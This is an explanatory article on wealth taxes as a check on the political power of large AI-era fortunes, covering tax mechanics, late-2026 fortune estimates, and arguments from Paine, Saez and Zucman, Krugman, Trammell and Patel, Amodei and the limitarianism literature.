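# Wealth taxes as a limit on the political power of AI fortunes

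## AI fortunes and what a wealth tax is

A net wealth tax is a tax on the value of what a person owns minus what the person owes. A government can charge it every year or only once. Governments have mostly levied wealth taxes to raise money. Some philosophers, economists and politicians think a tax on the very largest fortunes should instead aim mainly to limit their owners' political power, meaning the ability to change what a government does through money, access, media, expertise, public office or control of something the state needs. They add that AI makes such a limit more urgent, because shares in the companies that build AI, or that supply its chips and computing, have produced personal fortunes on a new scale. Opponents doubt that a tax would limit this power, or think it would reduce investment and liberty too much.

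### How a wealth tax differs from other taxes

A wealth tax covers nearly everything a person owns that has a price, including shares, bonds, houses, bank balances and private businesses. It is called a "net" wealth tax because mortgages and other debts are subtracted from the total, and it usually applies only to wealth above a threshold. With a rate of 2% and a threshold of $50 million, someone with $80 million in assets and $10 million in debts would owe 2% of $20 million, or $400,000. Norway, Spain and Switzerland levy such a tax every year. The US federal government does not, although American localities tax one form of wealth, real estate, generally without subtracting the mortgage.

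A wealth tax applies to the value of what a person owns, even if they have sold nothing and received no income that year. It is due even when their holdings have lost value. An income tax applies to what a person receives during the year, such as wages, interest and dividends. A capital gains tax applies to the rise in an asset's price, and in the US, as in most countries, it is generally due only when the owner sells. Inheritance and estate taxes apply when wealth passes on at death.

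The difference matters most for founders. Suppose a founder holds 100 million shares that cost almost nothing when the company began. Over one year the share price rises from $10 to $15, so the holding grows from $1 billion to $1.5 billion. The founder also draws a salary of $200,000. US federal income tax on the salary comes to a little under $40,000, less than 0.01% of the $500 million gain. The founder owes no capital gains tax because they sold no shares. A 2% tax on wealth above $50 million would come to $29 million.

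This founder would probably have to sell shares to pay the tax, and would owe capital gains tax on the sale, at a top federal rate of 23.8%. Raising $29 million after capital gains tax means selling about $38 million of stock, or about 2.5 million of the 100 million shares. Selling shares every year to pay the wealth tax would gradually reduce the founder's stake in the company. The founder may still get richer in dollars, since the share price can easily rise faster than the stake shrinks.

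Without a wealth tax, the founder has little need to sell shares, because banks lend against them and a loan is not income. If the founder dies still holding the stock, US law resets its cost, for tax purposes, to the market price at death, so nobody pays capital gains tax on the rise during the founder's life. The estate tax, at 40% above an exemption of $15 million, may still apply. When employees receive shares as pay, however, the US generally taxes the shares as wages. The low tax bill in the example applies to people who got their shares when they were worth almost nothing.

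### The main AI fortunes in late 2026

The two best-known trackers of personal wealth are the Bloomberg Billionaires Index and Forbes magazine's ranking. They use different methods and rarely agree exactly. Bloomberg put Elon Musk's fortune above $900 billion on December 3, according to NEWSru.co.il's *BBI* (2026). Forbes had put it at $890.4 billion two days earlier, according to Коммерсантъ's *Forbes* (2026), which also gives the magazine's figures for Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, and for Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta. IBTimes UK's *Jensen Huang's Fortune Falls $44B* (2026) also relies on Forbes for its estimate of the wealth of Jensen Huang, co-founder of the chipmaker Nvidia.

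| Owner | Estimated wealth | Date in 2026 | Main holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | more than $900 billion (Bloomberg) | December 3 | SpaceX and Tesla |
| Larry Page | $244 billion (Forbes) | December 1 | Alphabet, Google's parent |
| Sergey Brin | $221 billion (Forbes) | December 1 | Alphabet |
| Mark Zuckerberg | $215.5 billion (Forbes) | December 1 | Meta |
| Jensen Huang | $133 billion (Forbes) | December 1 | Nvidia |
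| Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders | about $20 billion (Fortune) | November 20 | Anthropic |

The figures include dates because the fortunes change greatly in value. Musk's fortune was $1.04 trillion on October 5, after a one-day gain of $65 billion, The Straits Times reported in *Musk is a trillionaire again as SpaceX claws back post-IPO slump* (2026). Two months later, his fortune had fallen by more than $100 billion, nearly as much as Huang's entire fortune.

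Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, first sold shares to the public in November, and published estimates of its co-founders' wealth range from about $20 billion to $24 billion each. The estimates differ almost entirely because they use share prices from different times. At the offer price of $83, each founder had about $19.9 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over* (Fore, 2026). *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50 on November 19, the first day of trading, and closed at $97.17. Bloomberg used the closing price to estimate about $24 billion each, or $166 billion for all seven, as reported in Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Creates $166 Billion Fortune For Seven Co-Founders*. By the next afternoon the price had fallen to about $85, and *Here's who's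 getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives an estimate of roughly $20 billion each.

Nearly all of this wealth is company stock. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports from the listing documents that each of Anthropic's founders holds between 237 million and 241 million shares. Each sold about 3.38 million in the offering, around 1.4% of what they had, for some $280 million. The rest is still in shares, and like the founder in the example above, they will owe no US capital gains tax on it until they sell. In late October, before the listing, *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) valued each holding at about $14 billion. So each founder became some $6 billion richer on paper in under four weeks, but only the gain on the shares they sold was taxable.

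For the others, the make-up of the fortune has to be inferred from how it moves with the share price. Nvidia's shares fell 25% in November, and Huang's estimated wealth also fell 25%, from $177 billion to $133 billion. In Bloomberg's separate estimate, a 9.3% fall in the shares earlier that month took $15.1 billion, or 9.1%, off a fortune of $166 billion, according to the figures in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang drops from world's top 10 richest after Nvidia chips sell-off* (2026). Since his wealth falls by almost the same percentage as the shares, he can own very little besides Nvidia. Brin gained over $10 billion on a day when Alphabet rose by more than 5%, which fits a fortune made up mostly of Alphabet shares, though the figures are too rounded to give a percentage. Page's wealth comes from the same company. Zuckerberg's is mostly Meta stock, and Musk's is overwhelmingly SpaceX and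 Tesla.

Some of these are only loosely "AI fortunes". Alphabet and Meta still earn most of their money from advertising, Tesla sells cars, and SpaceX launches rockets. But investors do seem to be paying for AI. In October, Morgan Stanley recommended SpaceX as a cheap way to invest in both space and AI. Among the world's 500 richest people, those in technology gained a combined $845 billion in the first nine months of 2026, while the average fortune outside technology shrank, according to Bloomberg figures in 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市造富，7位联合创始人跻身全球300大富豪* (2026).

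In a January 2026 essay that Fore summarizes, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and one of the seven, noted that John D. Rockefeller's oil fortune at its peak equaled about 2% of annual US economic output. The same share today would be about $600 billion. Musk's fortune is around 3% of output, which makes him about 1.5 times as rich as Rockefeller by this measure. Page's, the next largest in the table, is less than 1%.

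### Three aims that call for different rates

Most proposals to tax such fortunes aim to raise money. Californian unions gathered signatures for a one-time 5% tax on billionaires, which became Proposition 40, to pay for health care, education and food assistance, according to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks*. Other advocates mainly want to narrow the gap between the richest and everyone else. US senator Elizabeth Warren has called for new taxes on wealth and data centers so that Americans broadly share in the gains from AI. A third aim is to limit the political power of the rich, and someone with this aim could support the tax even if the government did nothing useful with the proceeds.

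An argument against one reason for a wealth tax may not address another. Axios quotes the Amazon founder Jeff Bezos as saying that doubling his taxes would do nothing for a teacher in Queens. That reply, whether good or bad, addresses people who want to raise revenue or help those with less, but not people who think Bezos has too much influence over the government.

The aims also call for different tax rates. Suppose a $100 billion fortune earns 7% a year and the total is then taxed, and that its owner spends none of it and does nothing to avoid the tax. At a rate of 2%, the fortune grows by almost 5% a year and reaches about $415 billion after thirty years. At 10%, it shrinks by nearly 4% a year and ends at about $32 billion.

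A finance ministry might well prefer the 2% tax, because from the twentieth year it collects more annually than the 10% tax. The 10% tax brings in five times as much in the first year, $10.7 billion against $2.1 billion, but its yield falls as the fortune does. Over the full thirty years it still collects more, about $196 billion against $139 billion, so the choice depends on how far ahead the ministry is looking. Anyone worried about the owner's power would prefer the 10% tax, since its falling receipts show that the fortune is shrinking, while the 2% tax leaves the owner four times as rich as before.

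A third way to judge a wealth tax is by its effect on inequality. If ordinary households' wealth grows by 4% a year while an AI fortune earns 7%, a tax of about 3% keeps the ratio between them steady, and a higher tax reduces it. But narrowing the gap may not reduce the owner's political power much. Halving a $200 billion fortune would visibly change inequality statistics, but its owner would still have $100 billion, more than anyone has ever spent on an election.

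Whether the tax recurs matters as much as the rate. A one-time 5% tax can raise a large sum, but a fortune growing at 7% makes up the loss within a year. On October 5 alone, Musk gained more than the $52 billion that such a tax would have taken from his fortune that day.

The right threshold also depends on the tax's aim. According to Fore, Anthropic's employees together held shares worth about $232 billion at the offer price, considerably more than the seven co-founders held. Few of those employees are billionaires, so a tax that starts at $1 billion would miss most of that money. This is a serious defect if the aim is to raise revenue. It matters less if the concern is a handful of people rich enough to sway a government, although several thousand new multimillionaires in one industry could also have some political influence.

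A few of the people who would pay have linked AI wealth to power. Amodei warned in his essay of a concentration of wealth that "will break society" and urged those leading the AI boom to give away "both their wealth and their power". OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, warned in an April policy paper that AI could concentrate wealth and power. According to Axios, the paper's remedies include a public wealth fund and taxes on AI-driven returns and automated labor. These differ from a wealth tax, which applies to what owners hold.

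A person can also control an AI company while owning few or none of its shares. A share is a claim on part of a company's value, while corporate control is the power to decide what the company does. Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders owns about 1.3% of the company, but together they hold 50.1% of the shareholder votes through one special share. Amazon and Google do not have a majority, even though their combined stakes are worth more than twice as much as the founders'. A wealth tax could take a good part of the founders' stock without changing who holds those votes.

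## The argument that wealth should be taxed to limit political power

The case for taxing wealth in order to limit political power has five premises:

1. Great wealth gives its owner political power.
2. The owner does not have to answer to anyone for how they use that power.
3. A tax can shrink the wealth.
4. Shrinking the wealth reduces the power.
5. The reduction in power is worth what the tax costs, for example in investment and liberty.

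If all five hold, limiting political power is reason enough to tax very large fortunes.

Evidence can decide three of these claims: whether money gets rich people the policies they want, whether a tax would shrink the largest fortunes, and whether their owners would then have less influence. The claim about accountability is partly moral, because some people do not mind that voters can remove a senator but not a donor, just as they do not mind that popular columnists have more influence than other citizens. The claim about costs is also partly moral. Economists can estimate how much investment a tax would discourage, but not how much lost investment a more equal say in government is worth.

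The fourth premise is open to doubt, because an owner who lost half of a very large fortune would still have plenty to spend on politics. According to a 2026 article in The New Republic, 150 billionaires spent about $2 billion on US federal races in 2024, roughly 0.2% of Elon Musk's present fortune. Advocates can reply that people spend more freely on politics when the sums mean little to them, so a smaller fortune would still lead to less spending. That is a plausible claim about behavior, but it needs its own evidence.

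### Paine's tax on estates

Thomas Paine, the English-born pamphleteer of the American Revolution, made an early version of the argument. Under England's law of primogeniture, a family's land passed to the eldest son, so great estates stayed whole from one generation to the next. In *The Rights of Man* (1792), Paine blamed the "overgrown influence" of these families for much of the corruption at elections and proposed a tax to break up their estates.

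The tax applied to the yearly income from an estate, at rates that rose with the income. The rate started at threepence in the pound (1.25%) and reached twenty shillings in the pound (100%) on income above £22,000. An owner could therefore keep no more than £12,370 a year, however large the estate.

Paine expected few families to pay the top rates. An estate bringing in £23,000 a year would owe £10,630 if one person held it. If the family divided it into five parts worth £4,000 a year each and one worth £3,000, the total tax would fall to about £1,030. (Paine printed £1,129, which does not match his own table.) Since the owner of a very large estate could keep little of the extra income, Paine thought self-interest would lead families to share the land among more relatives. He expected the tax to raise less than the one it would replace, and he did not consider revenue its main purpose.

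Paine was less hostile to fortunes that people had made themselves. He thought it "impolitic to set bounds to property acquired by industry", so he put his limit above what he believed anyone could earn by work. Most of the largest AI fortunes belong to founders, not heirs, so defenders of these fortunes could say that Paine would have left them alone. Critics could answer that nobody acquires $900 billion through their own work.

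Vanessa Williamson of the Brookings Institution and Jeremy Bearer-Friend of George Washington University recommend Paine's plan as an answer to today's billionaires, in an article excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *Williamson & Bearer-Friend* (2025). They call it a wealth tax, though his plan would have taxed the income from property, not its value. The same tax today would collect little from a founder whose shares pay no dividends.

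### Taxing fortunes as governments tax carbon

Economists call a tax "corrective" if it is meant to discourage something that harms other people. In January 2019, the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman used this idea to defend a proposal by Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic member of Congress, for much higher tax rates on the largest incomes. They wrote in *Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez’s Tax Hike Idea Is Not About Soaking the Rich* that very high tax rates on enormous incomes aim to prevent an "oligarchic drift", just as carbon taxes aim to reduce emissions. A Common Dreams (2019) article from the same month compared taxes on the very wealthy with tobacco taxes.

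In *Progressive Wealth Taxation* (2020), Saez and Zucman argued that a wealth tax could do more than an income tax to reduce the concentration of wealth, because it reaches what people already own. They mentioned the effect of concentrated wealth on democratic institutions as a long-standing concern. They also wanted the revenue, and estimated that a 1% tax on the wealth of the richest 0.1% of Americans would raise about $120 billion a year if nobody evaded it.

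The comparison with carbon is imperfect because a ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, while the political effect of a billion dollars depends on how the owner uses it. A wealth tax would charge the same to an owner who buys election advertising and one who buys yachts. Advocates can answer that the yacht buyer could turn to politics at any time. A second difference is that a government can base a carbon tax on an estimate of the damage each ton does, but it is hard to see how anyone would estimate the political damage from each extra billion dollars. The corrective argument can therefore justify a high tax rate, but it does not show what the rate should be.

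### Why a successful tax would collect less over time

Like a tobacco tax that leads smokers to quit, a wealth tax that shrinks fortunes reduces its own receipts, as the 10% tax did in the earlier example of a $100 billion fortune. The rate needed to shrink a fortune depends on how fast the fortune grows. If it grows by a fraction g each year and the government then takes a fraction t of the total, after one year it is (1 + g)(1 − t) times its old size. It shrinks if t is greater than g/(1 + g). For a fortune growing at 6% a year, the break-even rate is about 5.7%.

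Total receipts may stay high for a while if new billionaires keep appearing, as they have in AI. Falling receipts would not prove that the tax had worked, because they would also fall if owners moved shares into foundations they controlled, which would hardly change their power.

A government therefore cannot count on such a tax to pay for permanent programs. The article in The New Republic calls for taxes that reduce the wealth of the richest Americans and also fund childcare and affordable housing. A government could do both for some years, but the faster the tax shrank the fortunes, the sooner the government would need another way to fund these programs.

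Zucman's 2026 book, *We Need to Tax Billionaires*, avoids this problem by proposing a much lower rate. He wants a minimum annual tax of 2% on fortunes above $100 million, according to Carl Rhodes's review on the website of UTS, an Australian university. The book's main complaint is that billionaires escape taxes that everyone else pays. In France, Zucman estimates, the middle classes pay an overall tax rate of about 50% and the ultra-rich about 13%. Billionaires' wealth grows by about 6% a year on average, so under this tax their fortunes and the government's receipts would both keep rising.

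This may be enough to make billionaires pay a fair share, but it would not make them less rich than they are now. Saez and Zucman earlier modeled a 10% tax on wealth above $1 billion. They estimated that if it had begun in 1982, it would have cut the share of US wealth held by the 400 richest Americans by more than two-thirds.

### Krugman's spiral

In *Democracy in an Age of Powermaxxing* (2026), the economist Paul Krugman argues that low taxes help huge fortunes grow and that their owners use the resulting political power to win still more favorable policies, a cycle he calls a "downward spiral of oligarchy." He cites an estimate that the 400 richest Americans face an average tax rate of 24%, compared with 45% for high earners who live mainly on their pay.

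If Krugman is right, a wealth tax would have a lasting benefit, because it would weaken the people most likely to get it repealed. The tax would also become harder to pass the longer a country waited. But the spiral can be broken, since the US adopted steeply progressive taxes in the twentieth century. In *Will our Hyper-Gilded Age Usher in Genuine Populism?* (2026), Krugman predicts another backlash and thinks it has already begun.

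Krugman's examples of billionaires' power include Peter Thiel's funding of JD Vance's Senate campaign and Musk's control of parts of the federal government in 2025. Some people friendlier to the technology industry share the worry. The start-up investor Paul Graham, whom the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Dos Capital* (2026), used to claim that technology billionaires did not turn their money into political power. He now thinks some have tilted elections, paid for pardons or bought news media to promote their views, though he says this is still rare.

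In *AI in an Age of Oligarchy* (2026), Krugman argues that AI would probably have done less harm in the 1950s or 1960s, when the US had strongly progressive taxes and robust antitrust policy. An essay in the Washington Monthly (2026) calls for a ceiling on wealth partly because a billionaire who controls a popular AI system could use it to influence the public. But that power would come from running the company, so a wealth tax might not limit it.

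### How AI could shift income from workers to owners

The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel give a more general reason to expect AI to concentrate wealth. Their essay *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) starts from the French economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to keep growing because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think this claim was wrong about the past but will probably hold in the future.

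Capital means everything productive other than labor, such as tools, buildings and computers. As capital piles up, each piece of it earns less, just as a third hammer is not much use to someone with two hands. Workers become more valuable because they have more tools to use. Trammell and Patel think this is why capital's share of income in rich countries has mostly stayed between 20% and 40%. Robots that could do every job would not need workers to operate them, so they would stay useful however many there were.

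The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily capital can replace workers. In a standard model, the ratio of capital's income to labor's is proportional to (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ), where K/L is the amount of capital per worker. Suppose capital starts with a third of all income, and then capital per worker doubles. Capital's share falls to 20% if σ is 0.5 and rises to about 41% if σ is 2. Most estimates of σ for the past are below 1, but Trammell and Patel expect advanced AI to raise it well above 1, so that nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of capital.

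Those owners are few, since the richest 1% of American households hold 54% of the public stock that households own. Trammell and Patel also point out that many AI companies are private, so ordinary savers cannot buy their shares, although SpaceX and Anthropic have since gone public. They conclude that a global and highly progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme. They accept that the tax would slow growth more than it would today, because growth in a fully automated economy would depend on how much people saved.

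Many economists would rather tax what people spend. In a note they added in January 2026, Trammell and Patel grant that a flat tax on consumption, paid out equally to everyone, would distort the economy less. But ownership would still end up completely concentrated. They argue that anyone who objects to that concentration for political reasons needs a tax that takes a larger proportion of larger fortunes. The same objection applies to Musk's idea, reported by Axios, that the federal government should send everyone "universal high income" checks, which might end poverty without changing who owns the robots.

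### Replies to Trammell and Patel

The economist Brian Albrecht finds it plausible that capital's share of income will rise but doubts that it will approach 100%. If human work keeps any value, capital would have to accumulate forever for its share to get that high, and people invest only while the return covers their machines' loss of value and the reward they want for waiting. AI hardware goes out of date quickly. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), Albrecht calculates that if it loses 30% of its value a year and savers want 3% for waiting, each new machine has to earn more than 33% a year, however many machines already exist.

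The argument about power can hold despite this objection. If capital's share rose from 40% to 70% and stopped there, its owners would still be far richer compared with everyone else.

Albrecht also argues that workers would end up paying a tax on capital. Savers who want a certain after-tax return will invest less until capital becomes scarce enough to earn that return again. Workers then have less equipment, so their wages fall. A worldwide tax would not prevent this, because savers who could not move their money abroad could still spend it.

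This objection is serious if the aim is to help workers. But a tax meant to limit political power has done roughly what its advocates wanted if it leads a billionaire to spend a fortune on yachts, though the lower wages have to be weighed against that. Wages might also fall less than Albrecht fears, because he models a tax on all capital, whereas a tax on billionaires would leave everyone else free to invest.

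Mowshowitz thinks the scenario is implausible. If AI systems could do everything better than people, he sees no reason to expect that people would still own most of the capital, or that anyone would respect their property rights. He does not mind if someone else owns a galaxy, provided that he has plenty himself and the political system is stable, but he agrees that enough wealth soon becomes power. He would expect voters in such a world to tax or confiscate extreme fortunes if they still had the power to do so.

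### If governments no longer need their citizens

Ordinary people also have power because others need their cooperation. Workers can strike, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Amodei writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that democracy ultimately depends on the idea that the economy needs the whole population. He worries that democracy's social contract may stop working if AI takes away this leverage. Trammell and Patel raise the related danger that a ruling elite with an obedient robot army could put down a revolution without popular support.

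Trammell and Patel still think democracy could survive full automation. People may have power not only because production depends on them but also because they can cause destruction. AI may spread that ability widely, for example by making biological weapons easier to build. Trammell and Patel do not want citizens to threaten one another with viruses, but they suggest that, with some imagination, a society could find safer ways to give everyone enough power to demand a say.

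Jan Kulveit, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, finds this unconvincing. In a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay, he argues that people control the state partly because it depends on human minds, its security forces are human, and citizens can vote or revolt. He expects AI to weaken all of these at about the same time as it replaces human labor. Biological weapons would be a poor substitute, because they threaten people more than they threaten a state that runs on machines. A state that did fear them would have reason to treat its own population as a danger.

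If Kulveit is right, supporters of a wealth tax should act soon, while voters still have the leverage to pass one and make the rich pay it. But power might then depend mainly on who commands the AI systems and robots. That person could be a president or general with a modest fortune, whom a wealth tax would not affect.

### Amodei's case for taxing AI wealth

Amodei discusses inequality and the concentration of power separately. He supports progressive taxation, either general or aimed at AI companies, to deal with inequality. He thinks the extreme inequality he expects would morally justify such a tax. He also makes a "pragmatic argument" to billionaires that if they do not support a good version of the tax, they will get "a bad version designed by a mob".

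A billionaire can accept this argument without agreeing that billionaires have too much power. It should persuade only billionaires who think voters might impose a bad tax on them. If the very rich controlled policy as completely as some critics believe, they could ignore the warning.

Amodei fears that wealth could become so concentrated that a small group "effectively controls government policy", and he worries that this is already starting. He imagines AI, chip and related companies together worth about $30 trillion, and personal fortunes well into the trillions. He would normally take seriously the risk that taxes discourage innovation, but he thinks this risk would matter much less in an economy that grew by 10% to 20% a year and in which individuals had fortunes equal to a sizable part of annual output. He suggests that taxes and a revival of philanthropy could help with both inequality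 and the concentration of economic power.

Amodei does not endorse a wealth tax. He lists "poorly designed wealth taxes" among the proposals that would not address the real concerns about AI, and he does not describe a well-designed one. Personal fortunes are only part of what worries him. Data centers account for a substantial part of US economic growth, which ties the government's interests to those of the big technology companies. He sees the effects in the companies' reluctance to criticize the government and in the government's opposition to regulating AI. Because that influence comes from what the companies build, it would remain even if a tax halved every founder's fortune.

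## The case for an upper limit on personal wealth

Someone who thinks large fortunes give their owners too much political power still has to decide how large a fortune may be. Ingrid Robeyns, a philosopher at Utrecht University, argued in *Having Too Much* (2017) that nobody should have more than a certain amount of wealth, a view she called limitarianism. Her 2024 book, *Limitarianism*, suggests that governments should aim for a society in which nobody has more than about 10 million euros, dollars or pounds, roughly 1/2,000 of what each of Anthropic's co-founders has.

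### Bad in itself or bad for its effects

Robeyns objects to riches because of their effects in the world as it is, and she takes no position on whether they are bad in themselves. If everyone were flourishing and money could not buy influence, she would not object to billionaires.

It is probably wise not to rest the case for a limit on the claim that riches are bad in themselves. Huseby (2023), in *The Limits of Limitarianism*, imagines three worlds in which everybody has the same amount: 4, 9 or 11 units each. If the limit is 10, people who make that claim have to say that the world of 11s is in one respect the worst. Few would accept this, because everyone in that world is better off and nobody has more than anyone else.

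But an argument based on the effects of great wealth depends on facts. If a less burdensome policy could prevent the same effects, the argument would give no reason to limit wealth.

### The democratic argument

Robeyns's democratic argument starts from the principle that citizens should be political equals. Timmer (2018), in *Defending the Democratic Argument for Limitarianism*, takes this to mean that nobody should have more influence just because they are richer.

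Robeyns then argues that beyond some point, more money does not help a person to live well. She calls money above that point "surplus money". Its owner can spend it on politics without giving up anything that matters to a good life, while a poor person who gave $100 to a campaign might have to go without food. So the rich are both more able and more likely to spend money on politics. Following the political philosopher Thomas Christiano, Robeyns describes four ways in which they can turn it into power:

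- They fund parties and candidates, who feel indebted to them.
- They help decide who can afford to run for office, and so which issues come up.
- They buy media outlets, hire lobbyists and pay for think tanks, which changes what voters and officials believe.
- If they own large firms, they can threaten to move production abroad when a government plans a law they dislike.

Robeyns argues that political equality requires a limit on wealth itself, because she thinks it would not be enough to restrict the ways rich people turn money into political influence. Governments could, for instance, limit campaign donations or pay for public broadcasting. The philosopher Dean Machin has proposed making the super-rich choose between a 100% tax on wealth above a certain level and the loss of some political rights. Robeyns favors some reforms of this kind, but a billionaire who gave up the right to vote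 could still fund a think tank or call a minister. Rich people also get to know one another at expensive schools and clubs, and a government can do only so much about that.

This last step is open to question. Campaign finance laws would leave some inequality of influence, but so would a ceiling on wealth, and the laws might cost less. Robeyns herself allows that political reforms, combined with high but not confiscatory taxes, might reduce unequal influence enough that it would no longer be a concern, and she calls this an empirical question.

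### The argument from unmet needs

Robeyns's other argument is about what the money could do for people who need it. It applies if many people live in extreme poverty, if many others are badly deprived in some other way, such as being homeless, or if the world faces an urgent shared problem such as climate change. In each case, the argument also requires that governments could help if they had more money. Robeyns thinks all three conditions hold today, though one would be enough.

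Robeyns gives surplus money "zero moral weight" because it does not help its owner to flourish. She adapts a principle from the philosopher Thomas Scanlon, who holds that it is wrong not to prevent something very bad if you can do so with a slight or even moderate sacrifice. By her standard, giving up surplus money is no sacrifice, so all of it should go to urgent needs. Her view is less demanding than Peter Singer's argument about famine relief, which many readers take to mean that people should also give up piano lessons and holidays abroad.

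Huseby points out that, under this argument, the rich could keep any surplus money not required to meet needs. Robeyns expects the needs to exceed the surplus. Either way, the argument is little help to someone whose main worry is political power, because it gives no reason to object to a society that looked after everyone in need and let a few billionaires run the government.

### How Robeyns sets the limit

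In 2017 Robeyns expressed her limit, the "riches line", as an amount per year. Citizens would decide together which living conditions a fully flourishing life requires, such as good health care, housing, education and transport. A decent car might be on the list, but a private jet would not. Economists would then work out how much these conditions cost.

To compare someone with the line, the proposed method would add the person's yearly income to what their assets would pay each year if exchanged for a lifelong pension. It would then subtract taxes and the costs of earning a living, and adjust for disability and household size.

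Robeyns gives €200,000 a year as an illustrative line. If assets earn 3% a year after inflation, someone with 40 years to live and no other income would reach it with about €4.6 million, and someone with 15 years to live with about €2.4 million. Adjusting for age makes sense in a measure of how well a person can live, but it is odd in a measure of political power, because a million euros buys as many election advertisements for an old person as for a young one.

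Robeyns's 2024 book proposes two limits. The ethical limit, about 1 million euros, dollars or pounds per person, is for people to observe in their own lives. Robeyns thinks that in a country with good public services and pensions, nobody needs more than this to live well. The political limit, about 10 million, is for governments to aim at when designing taxes and other institutions. It is higher partly because governments have to consider incentives and what they can enforce. Both are rough figures for rich countries like the Netherlands, and the democratic argument doesn't show that wealth starts to threaten democracy at 10 million rather than at 3 million or 100 million.

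Robeyns and several colleagues also surveyed the Dutch public, in a study published in 2021. They described families with increasingly expensive lifestyles and asked which had more than anyone needs. Most respondents could draw a line, usually in the low millions of euros. The survey supports Robeyns's belief that a public debate could settle on a riches line. But people can think a family has more than it needs without thinking the state should take the excess. The question was also about living standards, not political influence.

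### Whether a ceiling would make citizens equal

Volacu and Dumitru (2018), in *Assessing Non-intrinsic Limitarianism*, argue that a ceiling would not secure political equality. Timmer repeats their example of a democracy in which everyone has exactly €100,000 and nobody may have more. One citizen spends her money on an expensive holiday, while another spends hers on politics, together with like-minded friends, and ends up with much more influence. Volacu and Dumitru conclude that political inequality needs other remedies.

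The example is a weaker objection than it seems, because both citizens had the same amount of money and one cared more about politics, so neither has more influence because she is richer. Timmer adds that a ceiling does not have to solve the whole problem. It would make political spending a more similar sacrifice for everyone. It would also bring people's interests closer, so that someone who lobbied for her own benefit would be more likely to help others too.

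Caranti and Alì (2021) make a stronger version of the objection in *The Limits of Limitarianism*. Robeyns's ceiling allows large differences in wealth below it once urgent needs are met. A person just under the limit could give up a few luxuries to pay for a political campaign, while a cleaner with no savings could not. Robeyns accepts that people below the limit might save up for an occasional luxury, such as flying across the continent to a party, but they could spend those savings on politics instead.

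The American policy analyst Ben Ritz makes a similar point in the debate *Should Billionaires Exist?* He says people worth $50 million can still make huge campaign contributions, so taxing away everything above that would hardly change how politicians behave. Amy Hanauer and Igor Volsky, who support a wealth tax, reply that billionaires' power goes well beyond donations, since they also own media outlets and companies with large government contracts.

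Ritz also overlooks how much harder a limit on wealth would make the largest donations. According to Hanauer and Volsky, Elon Musk gave more than $250 million to Donald Trump and other Republicans before joining the administration. If nobody could have more than $10 million, 25 people would have to give everything they owned to match that, or 2,500 people would have to give 1% each. A president could safely ignore any one of those 2,500, but together they might still get their way on questions where they all agreed, such as their own taxes.

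### Fixed and relative ceilings

Huseby doubts that limitarianism is a separate principle. If everyone were equally super-rich, nobody's wealth would give them a political advantage, so he thinks the problem must be inequality. Suppose the limit is 10 and two people have 5 and 15. Limitarianism is satisfied once the richer person is down to 10, even if the other still has only 5. A principle of equality would transfer the extra 5 to the poorer person, so that both had 10. Huseby sees the democratic argument as a case for equality, and the argument from unmet needs as a case for making sure that everyone has enough.

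Robeyns (2023) replies in *Why Limitarianism?* that she meant limitarianism as a guide to practical problems, to be combined with other principles. People who disagree about how equal a society should be could still agree that nobody should have a billion dollars. This answer seems good enough for anyone designing a tax, who has little reason to care whether the ceiling is a principle in its own right. But Robeyns accepts Huseby's point that large inequalities are what undermine political equality. She grants that the democratic argument may therefore need a ceiling that depends on what other people have, and that this ceiling may differ from the riches line.

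A fixed ceiling on wealth allows one rich person to outspend far more citizens in a poorer society. Imagine two societies with a ceiling of $10 million. The median household has $200,000 in the first, close to the US figure in 2022, and $20,000 in the second. Someone at the ceiling who gives 1% of their wealth to a campaign gives $100,000 in either society. To match that, 50 median households would have to give 1% of their wealth in the first society, and 500 in the second. Lower prices in the poorer society would probably make things worse, because the $100,000 would buy more advertising and hire more staff where wages are low.

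A ceiling of 50 times median household wealth would be $10 million in a society where the median is $200,000 and $1 million in one where it is $20,000. In both, it would take 50 median households to match the wealth of a donor at the ceiling.

Caranti and Alì propose a relative limit of this kind, a cap on the ratio between what the richest and poorest groups have. They would set separate caps for income and wealth, using evidence about when money lets one group dominate another politically. Icardi, in *A Neo-Republican Argument for Limitarianism*, would likewise set the limit where wealth gives people disproportionate opportunities for influence, even if they could flourish with less. She argues that people are not free if others have unchecked power over them, even if no one uses it.

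Relative limits may harm incentives less, because the rich can get richer as long as everyone else does too. If the median in the richer society doubled, the ceiling would rise to $20 million. A 2016 Israeli law applies the same idea to pay by limiting senior managers in financial firms to 35 times their firm's lowest salary. Managers who want to earn more therefore have a reason to raise the lowest wages. This incentive would be much weaker under a national wealth cap, since hardly any employer can do much to change a whole country's median wealth.

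Relative limits also give odd results in very poor places. Robeyns notes that the best-off person in an overcrowded refugee camp may be someone who owns a knife, and it would be absurd to call that person rich. The choice of comparison group also matters. Many households have no net wealth, so a limit set as a multiple of what the very poorest have would be zero. Caranti and Alì suggest using the average for a larger group at the bottom.

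For the largest AI fortunes, the choice between a fixed and a relative ceiling makes little difference. Under a fixed ceiling of $10 million, a founder worth $20 billion would keep 0.05% of it. Under a relative ceiling of 1,000 times a $200,000 median, the founder would keep $200 million, which is still only 1%.

### Whether limitarianism requires a 100% tax

Robeyns thinks that people have a moral duty not to be rich and that the state should enforce it, by taxing surplus money away or by arranging the economy so that nobody accumulates any. Taken literally, her proposal means a 100% tax on everything above the limit. Libertarians who follow Robert Nozick reject it as a violation of property rights, and Jessica Flanigan and Christopher Freiman have defended billionaires against it.

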